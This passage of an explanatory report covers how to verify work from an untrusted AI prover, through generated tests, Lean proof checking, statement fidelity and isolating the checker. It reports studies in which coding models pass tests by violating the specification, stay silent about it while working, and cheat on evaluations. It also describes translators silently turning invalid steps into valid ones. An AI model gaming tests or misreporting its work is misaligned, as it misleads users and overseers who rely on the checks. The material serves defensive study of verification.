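To replace them, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a generator for each problem, a program that produces test inputs, including very large inputs and unusual cases. Another model wrote a validator, a program that rejects illegal inputs. If the validator found an error, the first model had to revise its generator. For problems with several correct answers, such as ordering items according to rules, a model also wrote a program to check whether an answer was acceptable.

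They then compared the old and new tests on 1.72 million real contest submissions with known verdicts. For each problem, they measured the share of correct submissions that passed and the share of wrong ones that failed. Either measure alone can be misleading. For over 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the old tests failed at least 90% of wrong submissions, but also at least 90% of correct ones, so they were useless for telling the two apart.

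The quality of the tests mattered more than their number. Over 80% more problems met a given standard on both measures with only 25 new tests per problem than with the roughly 101 in CodeContests, and nearly twice as many did with 98 new tests.

The known verdicts come from the contest sites, whose tests also miss bugs, as the 1,046 programs in the study by Deng and colleagues show. A wrong program that passed a site's tests would count as correct here. The validators can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that a model sometimes overlooked a rule when writing a validator, and they had no automatic way to catch this. Human experts make similar mistakes. For example, a problem in the 2007 world finals of a major programming contest had an incorrect test.

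### Passing tests without meeting the specification

A prover that can see the tests may write a program that passes them without doing what the user asked. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens by making tests that contradict the specification. In the digit-counting example, they changed the expected answer for one input from 2 to 3. A correct program now fails, so any program that passes must violate the specification. They told the models to follow the specification rather than the tests, so the ideal pass rate was zero.

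*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran newer models on the tasks with short programming problems. In the other tasks in the table, a model has to fix a bug in a real software project.

| Model | Task | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Software repairs, one wrong test | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Software repairs, contradictory tests | 54% |
| GPT-5 | Short problems, one wrong test | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Short problems, one wrong test | 43% |
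| Claude Opus 5.5 | Short problems, one wrong test | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Short problems, one wrong test | 3.3% |

None of the three Claude models passed a short problem with contradictory tests. Counting those tasks too, their rates were 21.7%, 2.8% and 1.7%.

The two studies used different instructions, and wording has a large effect, so these figures don't show how GPT-5 compares with the Claude models. On short problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Ghosh added single sentences to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had passed 22 of 60 impossible tasks. The model passed 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 1 when told not to tailor its code to the tests. It did as well as before on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

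In Ghosh's study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not mention what they had done in any of their 52 cases while working, though Claude Haiku 5.5 did in two of its three. When Ghosh asked for a final report, all three models disclosed it every time. A model judge caught all 55 cases from these reports alone, and having the full record of the work made no difference. This result depends on honest reports, which a judge can't assume from an untrusted prover. Zhong and colleagues found that model judges caught 86–89% of cases on short problems but only 42–65% on software repairs.

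Gaming also makes it harder to measure what models can do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the evaluator METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested. METR's estimate of the length of tasks the model can complete, measured in human working time, ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Cursor, a coding-tool company, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of the tests in a standard environment but 82.0% in a stricter one.

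Impossible tasks are artificial, so they don't show how often a passed test is misleading in ordinary work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied this with 30 programming projects, from a small data parser to an operating system. Coding agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined the features. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group rows, while a hidden test would check both in one query. The specification also required the combinations, so a complete program would pass both sets.

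The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43–48 percentage points. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in project size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

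A program that passes visible tests but fails hidden ones may contain an honest mistake rather than be gaming the tests, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out. Zhao and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they call the whole SpecBench gap reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, as one would expect if many failures were ordinary bugs. On impossible software repairs, by contrast, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed the tests more. The SpecBench gap is best read as a measure of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality, whatever the cause.

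### Hidden tests, generated tests and independent specifications

Hiding the tests makes it hard to write a program just to pass them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests for software repairs, the rate of gaming fell to nearly zero. But the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, since they could no longer use the tests to find mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance, but prevented only some of the gaming. Developers can instead show some tests and hide others, as in SpecBench, provided the agent cannot access the hidden ones.

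Feedback can weaken this protection if an agent can try again after each failure. Zhong and colleagues found that, even when tests were visible, repeated attempts raised the average rate of gaming on contradictory software repairs from 33% to 38%, while the pass rate on ordinary repairs rose from 80% to 83%. Like any tests, hidden tests can also miss errors. The program that confused 0 with "no minimum" passed its official tests even though they were hidden.

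Newly generated tests can catch bugs that a fixed set misses, and a prover can't prepare for inputs that don't exist yet. The generators from Wang and colleagues can produce any number of new tests from different random seeds. Arbiter designs an input for the particular program it is judging. In both cases, the judge still needs the right output or a way to check it. New software usually lacks the reference solutions that come with contest problems.

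Someone other than the prover should write the specification, because a prover that writes both the program and its specification can describe a bug as intended behaviour. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of these experiments compares specifications written by the prover with independent ones. They do show that a separate specification can reveal bad tests. In Ghosh's study, the model judge flagged five programs that had passed the supposedly ordinary versions of the tasks. In three of them, the agent had followed a visible test that contradicted the written description, which was an error in the original benchmark.

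An honest prover that is allowed to object can also cite a separate specification when the tests are wrong. Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help. On software repairs with contradictory tests, this option reduced the rate of gaming from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

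## Using a proof checker and reading the statement it proved

A passed test gives a judge evidence only about the inputs someone tried, while a mathematical proof can cover every input. But the proof holds only if each step is valid, and experts can take months to check a long one. A *proof assistant* is software that does this checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

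Writing formal proofs used to be slow. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now write far longer proofs in days, so a judge may receive a proof that long for any claim that someone can state in formal language.

Hales calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces it with a tiny theorem:

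```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The *statement* is `2 = 2`, and the *proof* is whatever follows `by`. Here that is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Replacing it with `rfl`, short for reflexivity, completes the proof, because everything equals itself.

People writing longer proofs use many tools, including AI systems, to find the steps. How they find the steps doesn't matter, because a small program called the *kernel* then checks every one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a proof counts only once it has passed the kernel, though cautious users also run independent checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

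The kernel also needs *axioms*, which are assumptions it accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, including the axiom of choice. An author could cheat by adding the theorem itself as a fourth axiom and then citing it. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, so this trick is easy to detect.

The judge therefore doesn't have to read the proof, but does have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Many definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that people have built since 2017. According to Hales, it contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

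### Seventeen million lines and a two-line statement

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

The statement takes up two lines, which Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces. In ordinary notation, they assert the following for every complex number *s*:

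If ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not a negative even integer, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. A number theorist can compare this statement with the textbook version in a minute. The only unfamiliar part is the condition *s* ≠ 1. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one and the statement excludes that point.

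The two lines also depend on Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers. Sutherland put the statements of the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems in one file, along with everything they depend on. The file contains 51,692 definitions, theorems and other declarations, compared with about 1.47 million for the full proof. Most judges wouldn't read even the smaller file, but they have good reason to trust it, because experts had vetted Mathlib's statement before this proof existed. Many other theorems also use the same definitions, so a mistake in them would probably have caused problems there.

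The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). They organised their checks around four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena blog, 2026).

| Question about a Lean proof | How the communities answered it for the Riemann hypothesis |
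|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

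Software can answer the last three. Compiling the code means having Lean process every definition and proof and report any errors, which can require a powerful computer. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote the 13 million lines of Anthropic's Lean proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the proof, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent Buzzard one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A judge without such a machine has to rely on other people's runs. Checking an exported proof can be quick, however. One of the independent checkers that Sutherland ran took just over three minutes on the Riemann proof, using 64 processor threads.

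### Comparing the formal statement with the original claim

Buzzard's question about matching statements still needs a reader. Fermat's Last Theorem asserts that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right:

For all *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* in ℕ, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers. Many mathematicians start them at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, because a well-formed statement can be false. To fix it, the author has to require that *a*, *b* and *c* be greater than zero.

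This mistake would not fool a judge for long, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the original claim is more dangerous, because the prover can supply a valid proof of something the judge didn't ask about.

A valid proof may also prove something other than the headline result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with such code, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary of the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could assume that it did.

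Some statements are also very long once a reader includes their definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026. Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups, so the statement relies on an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. The statement's file imports over 250,000 lines of that library, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter.

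Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and he considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so Axiom's system could not have proved it. This argument works less well for other mistakes. If the list had an extra entry, for example, it would still be true that every finite simple group is on the list, so the theorem could still be proved.

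### Defects in published Lean problems

Developers measure AI provers with benchmarks, which are collections of mathematical problems stated in Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five of these benchmarks. Their software searched 13 released versions, about 10,000 problems in all, for patterns that can change a statement's meaning, such as dividing by something that might be zero.

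The software produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, it also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or had no real content. About half of the 398 come from the ProverBench benchmark, where the software found 199 uses of axioms. The other findings are warnings that a person still has to assess, and many are false alarms. Several of the 13 versions also share problems, so the totals don't give an error rate.

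A missing hypothesis can make a true claim false. In one competition problem, the task is to show that pairs of 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all lie in the same place, there is only one midpoint. The benchmark's maintainers later added the condition.

It can be hard to tell what a missing hypothesis does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also list an exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the condition, which they call essential, that a vector space is finite-dimensional. But the subspace that the exercise asks for also exists in infinite-dimensional spaces, by the axiom of choice, so the Lean statement is still true and is more general than the exercise.

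Subtraction causes subtler problems. The natural numbers have no negatives, so in Lean 2 − 3 = 0 when the numbers are natural. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares two sets, where *a* and *b* can be any positive whole numbers:

- *M* contains the numbers of the form *a*² + 1, which are 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on.
- *N* contains the numbers of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5.

The correct answer is that *N* contains everything in *M* and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes the first few members of *N*.

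| *b* | *b*² − 4*b* + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same formula with Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

When *b* is 2, for example, 4 − 8 becomes 0 instead of −4, and adding 5 gives 5 instead of 1. *N* now lacks 1 and 2. Since 2 is in *M*, the Lean statement is false, and *M* contains *N* instead of *N* containing *M*. A reader who knows the algebra but not Lean would see nothing wrong with the formula.

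Contradictory hypotheses are worse for a judge, because they make a statement trivial to prove. Another CombiBench problem is about an endless sequence of letters that repeats every *N* letters and has no shorter period. The early Lean version required that no number below *N*, including 0, be a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period. No sequence could meet the requirement, so the theorem would have been true with any conclusion.

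Developers sometimes warn their models about these mistakes. The instructions printed in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbid the model to weaken a claim or choose definitions that make it empty. They tell the model to leave the proof open if it can't prove the faithful statement, since "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". Such instructions help with a cooperative model, but a judge can't assume that an untrusted prover will follow them.

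Defects in formal statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave them to two AI provers that had solved none of the originals. One prover solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. On another benchmark, pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a version in which people had repaired weakened statements.

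The same two effects matter to a judge. An accidentally false statement prevents an honest prover from proving a true claim, a failure of completeness. A weakened statement can let a wrong claim pass, a failure of soundness, and a prover may find the weakness before anyone else does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until then.

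### Ways to test statement fidelity

A judge who can't read Lean might ask a language model whether the formal statement matches the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Several other methods use the proof checker itself to look for bad statements.

Trying to prove the negation of a formal statement can expose a bad translation. If a prover succeeds, the statement is false. When the original claim is known to be true, the translation must therefore be wrong. Developers already use this check to filter statements. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover tries to disprove statements while it tries to prove them, and that Leanstral, a system from Mistral AI, tries to prove the negation of any property it fails to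 prove.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) extended the method to false claims. They took steps from mathematical solutions that people had marked as valid, and made an altered copy of each that was meant to be invalid. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translator should turn a valid step into a true statement and an invalid one into a false statement.

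The four specialised translators often turned invalid steps into provable statements, which Cornish and colleagues call *silent correction*. In one altered step, *x* had to satisfy 3ˣ = 5, and the translator Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the wrong conclusion followed automatically. Kimina had correctly declared *x* to be a real number in its translation of the unaltered step.

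The specialised translators that handled valid steps best were also the most likely to correct invalid ones. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, corrected invalid steps much less often. Silent correction is a serious problem for a judge checking whether a doubtful step is right, because the proof checker will approve the corrected version.

The method can show that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1 would pass.

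**Proving two incompatible answers.** Some problems have exactly one answer, so a faithful formal statement should be provable for only one value. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, trained a prover to look for statements that can be proved for more than one. In their example, some children share 12 candies and each child gets 4, so there are 3 children. The formal translation left out the 4 candies per child and only required the number of children to divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

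This test flagged at least 6.1% of the statements written by openly available translators, and 1.8% of those written by GPT-5.6 Sol. If a problem has only one answer, a flag on its statement is always correct. But the test finds only statements that are too loose. If the translator had written that each child gets 3 candies, only the wrong answer, 4, would be provable, and the test would not flag the statement.

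**Formalising the claim's consequences separately.** In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) have a model read the original claim and write several related statements, called probes. Some should follow from the claim and some should not. A model translates the probes into Lean separately from the claim, and a prover tests which probes follow from the claim's Lean translation.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how this could work. A correct statement of the theorem should imply that 1³ + 1³ ≠ 1³, but not that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, which is false. The misstated version implies both, as anyone can check by substituting the numbers, so the second probe exposes the mistake.

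Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements. It caught 89.6% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge caught 63.3%, and checking only that the statement was well-formed caught 41.2%.

If 100 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the method would, at these rates, pass about 10 of them along with 873 faithful ones. About 1.2% of the statements that pass would be wrong, down from 10%. The figure could be higher against a dishonest prover, because the test set contained controlled errors rather than errors chosen to escape detection. The model that translates the probes may also misread the original claim in the same way as the model that translated the main statement.

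None of these tests replaces reading a short statement. They are most useful when there are too many statements to read, or when the definitions are thousands of lines long.

### A proved theorem with an unchecked written argument

The prover may supply a written argument in ordinary language along with the Lean proof. Even if the formal statement is faithful and the proof is valid, the proof need not follow that argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a successful Lean proof therefore gives no assurance that the written argument is correct.

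Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra an argument that used the wrong factors, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the product of these factors is −1, but the original expression equals 1. They asked it to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model replaced the wrong factors with the right ones and returned a proof that compiled. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

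Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches between a paper and a Lean proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. Both show that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorems need *m* + 5, so they are weaker. The paper also has a bound on pressure that differs from its Lean counterpart and is proved by a different method.

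These mismatches do not cast doubt on the blow-up theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error. They object to treating the code as a check of the paper's lemmas and reasoning. The Lean proof doesn't support the *m* + 4 bound, so someone still has to check the paper's argument before a mathematician uses the bound in other work.

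They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully. An expert may still be able to work out what a particular lemma means, so this result is a weaker practical objection than the mismatches themselves.

The judge therefore has to decide whether to check the theorem or the written argument for it. A faithful statement and a valid proof are enough to show that the theorem is true, regardless of the written argument. Checking the argument itself requires a translation that follows it step by step, or a person who reads it.

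### Proofs about software

Proof assistants can also check claims about programs. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether any make it crash.

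Unlike the tests, the proofs cover every input up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 test programs, each of which passes its input to part of a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The guarantee holds in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

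The guarantee does not cover:

- wrong results that don't cause a crash, such as a decompressed file with the wrong contents
- parts of a library that the test programs never use
- inputs of 64 megabytes or more
- versions compiled for other types of processor
- real hardware or operating systems that behave differently from the model

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and are written in Rocq, another proof assistant. As with the Riemann hypothesis, nobody has to read the proofs, but a judge does need to know what they prove. The Russian technology site OpenNET explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that software converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, which Claude then had to prove. Claude therefore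 could not make its task easier by choosing a weaker property. While working on the proofs, it also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

OpenNET also reports a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows the published specification of the zlib format. This is a stronger kind of result because it covers what the code is supposed to do, not only whether it crashes. The judge then has to check that the formal specification matches the published one, which takes more work than checking a rule against crashes.

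A proof about a program can also go wrong if it uses an inaccurate description of the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe a software toolkit in Lean and look for faults. This led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, point out that such a run finds bugs but doesn't establish that the code is correct. The proofs apply to Claude's description of the code, which may leave out the behaviour that causes a fault.

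Developers can reduce this risk by not letting the prover write the description. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, a separate program translates Rust code into Lean, and the researchers run both versions on the same inputs to see whether they agree. Anthropic and Theorem worked directly with the compiled instructions, so their proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they do depend on the processor model being accurate.

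## Keeping the checker out of the prover's control

The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem depend on an accurate model of a processor, and every other check depends on something similar. The *trusted computing base* of a check is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for its result to be reliable. A fault anywhere in it can let a wrong answer pass. The table lists the main parts of this base for three checks, along with the data that nobody may alter. All three also depend on the operating system and hardware.

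| | String match | Test run | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that must stay fixed | The source text | The tests and expected outputs | The formal statement, its definitions and the permitted axioms |
| Software that gives the verdict | The code that strips punctuation and searches | The test harness, which runs the program and compares outputs | The kernel |
| Software underneath | The tool that extracted the text, for example from a PDF | The compiler or interpreter, and the libraries | The tool that exports the proof, and the compiler and runtime that the kernel uses |

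The prover is not one of the trusted components. It can be arbitrarily large and unreliable, provided that it only supplies evidence and does not choose the claim, edit the checker or share the checker's process. A process is a running program with its own memory. If the prover's code ran inside the checker's process, it could change the checker's memory.

Running the checker in the same process as the prover's code is dangerous in Lean because a Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean compiles the file. A judge who compiles the prover's file therefore runs the prover's code. Lean's official guide, *Validating a Lean Proof*, recommends different checks for honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, and malicious proofs, which are written to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

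### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

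The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it passed. Leonardo de Moura is Lean's chief architect, and the account describes two unrelated bugs:

- Lean's kernel failed to check certain arguments in a complicated kind of type definition, so an invalid expression could hide there.
- The copy of nanoda did check that place, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. Its developers had fixed this bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, and the copy was a week old.

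The disproof hid an expression in the place that Lean's kernel did not inspect, and the old nanoda accepted that expression. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs, which would also explain the timing.

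### Whether independent checkers catch errors

Two days after the report, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, used the case to argue against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no instance where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Independent checking also requires the proof assistant to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson suggests that, despite this burden, the second checker may fail too.

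Paulson prefers smaller kernels. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated type definitions, and the bug was in one of them. Isabelle derives such definitions from a few basic axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. For readers who care most about avoiding false theorems, Paulson recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

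De Moura replies that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker. As further evidence, the postmortem reports that Nanoda caught all the other programming mistakes that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found in Lean's kernel using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity.

The notes for a later Lean release support de Moura on this point. They distinguish kernel bugs that work only from inside the kernel's process from those that still work when the proof is exported and checked elsewhere. The second kind can get a false theorem past the recommended procedure unless the judge also runs a checker such as nanoda.

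This evidence is consistent with Paulson's historical point. Selsam was looking for bugs, and nanoda rejected the examples. De Moura does not describe a case where nanoda gave the first warning about a proof people had already accepted. But a judge facing an untrusted prover needs to know whether a second checker would stop an attack, and for these bugs it would. A current copy of nanoda would also have stopped the Collatz disproof because, according to Lean's notes on the fix, nanoda did not have the kernel's bug.

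Stored proofs also let the judge pass an untrusted prover's proof to a separate process as plain data, without running any of the prover's code. De Moura considers this one of their main benefits, and Paulson's comparison with the spare car leaves it out.

### Five protections for a proof checker

Lean's developers and users now combine several protections. Each one stops some attacks and leaves the judge with something else to trust.

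| Protection | What it prevents | What the judge still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the statement | The prover proves an easier theorem | The statement matches the original claim |
| List the permitted axioms | The prover assumes what it should prove | The kernel really checked the proof |
| Export the proof and recheck it, with the prover's code in a sandbox | The prover's code interferes with the checker | The kernel, the exporter, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware |
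| Run several kernels | The prover exploits a bug in one kernel | No false proof passes all of them |
| Use a kernel proved consistent | The prover exploits a programming mistake in that kernel | The underlying set theory, the compiler and the runtime |

One protection is not enough, as the pseudonymous Sonny shows in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* with six misleading Lean files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Listing the axioms exposes two of them. A third skips the kernel, so only rechecking exposes it. The other three change the meaning of the statement, and every kernel accepts them, so a person has to read the definitions.

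Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, checks whether a prover has proved the theorem it was given. It takes a *challenge file* containing the theorem and a solution file from the prover. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a solution that passes proves the same statement as the challenge file, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel.

The judge must be able to trust the challenge file completely. A contributor to the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive warns that generating the file from an untrusted source, such as an AI system, is "an easy trap". EasyProver, the system in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, does not let the prover choose the theorem. On the paper's new program-verification tasks, a separate AI agent first writes each statement, and the prover can then change only the proof. This prevents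 the prover from introducing errors into the statement, though the statement can still be wrong.

The freeze also has to cover the definitions that the theorem uses. In early experiments, Pegden (2026, *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy*) found that one wrong definition buried in the code often changed the meaning of every theorem the agents were supposed to prove. Pegden's system, Trellis, therefore identifies the definitions that affect each main theorem, and a person approves them before the proving starts. The agents can't change them afterwards without a new review.

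This can leave a person with little to read. Trellis translated a paper on Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, into 12,854 lines of Lean in about two days, but the meaning of the paper's main theorem depended on only two definitions outside Lean's standard libraries.

**Listing the axioms.** A list of permitted axioms also limits how far a proof can rely on compiled code. Lean lets a proof settle a step by running a compiled program, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean records this use as an extra axiom, so a judge who permits only the three standard axioms rules such steps out.

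Compiled code can be wrong even when the kernel is right. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny, nonsensical "proof" that Lean's editor marked as correct. The proof exploited a function for cutting up text whose compiled version behaved differently from its logical definition. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the problem while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

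**Rechecking in a sandbox.** A sandbox is a restricted environment that keeps a program from changing anything outside it. Comparator compiles the prover's file in a sandbox, exports the resulting proof and gives it to the kernel to check. In a February 2026 Zulip discussion, James Hanson calls this much more airtight than lean4checker, an older tool that catches only basic tampering.

A bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the benefit of isolating the prover's code. The bug let a metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem, but only from inside the kernel's own process. According to Lean's notes on the fix, dated July 22, 2026, it did not affect Comparator. The Collatz bug, fixed six days later, did affect Comparator, because the error occurred when the kernel read the exported proof, and isolating the prover's code could not prevent that.

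Comparator's guarantee also depends on the solution not escaping the sandbox and on the judge not running Comparator from an account with administrator rights. Reservoir adds that the sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware.

**Running several kernels.** With nanoda switched on, Comparator's guarantee needs only one of the two kernels to be correct. The benefit depends on how much the kernels' mistakes differ, as with a panel of model judges. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer copied that part of the kernel's design.

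Independent checkers can find errors that ordinary tests miss. *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out that these bugs usually lie in places the developer did not think to test, but another developer may. Lean's slides from June 2026 describe a public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, where anyone can submit a kernel and compare its verdicts with those of others. When verdicts differ, at least one kernel is wrong, but kernels can also agree on a wrong verdict.

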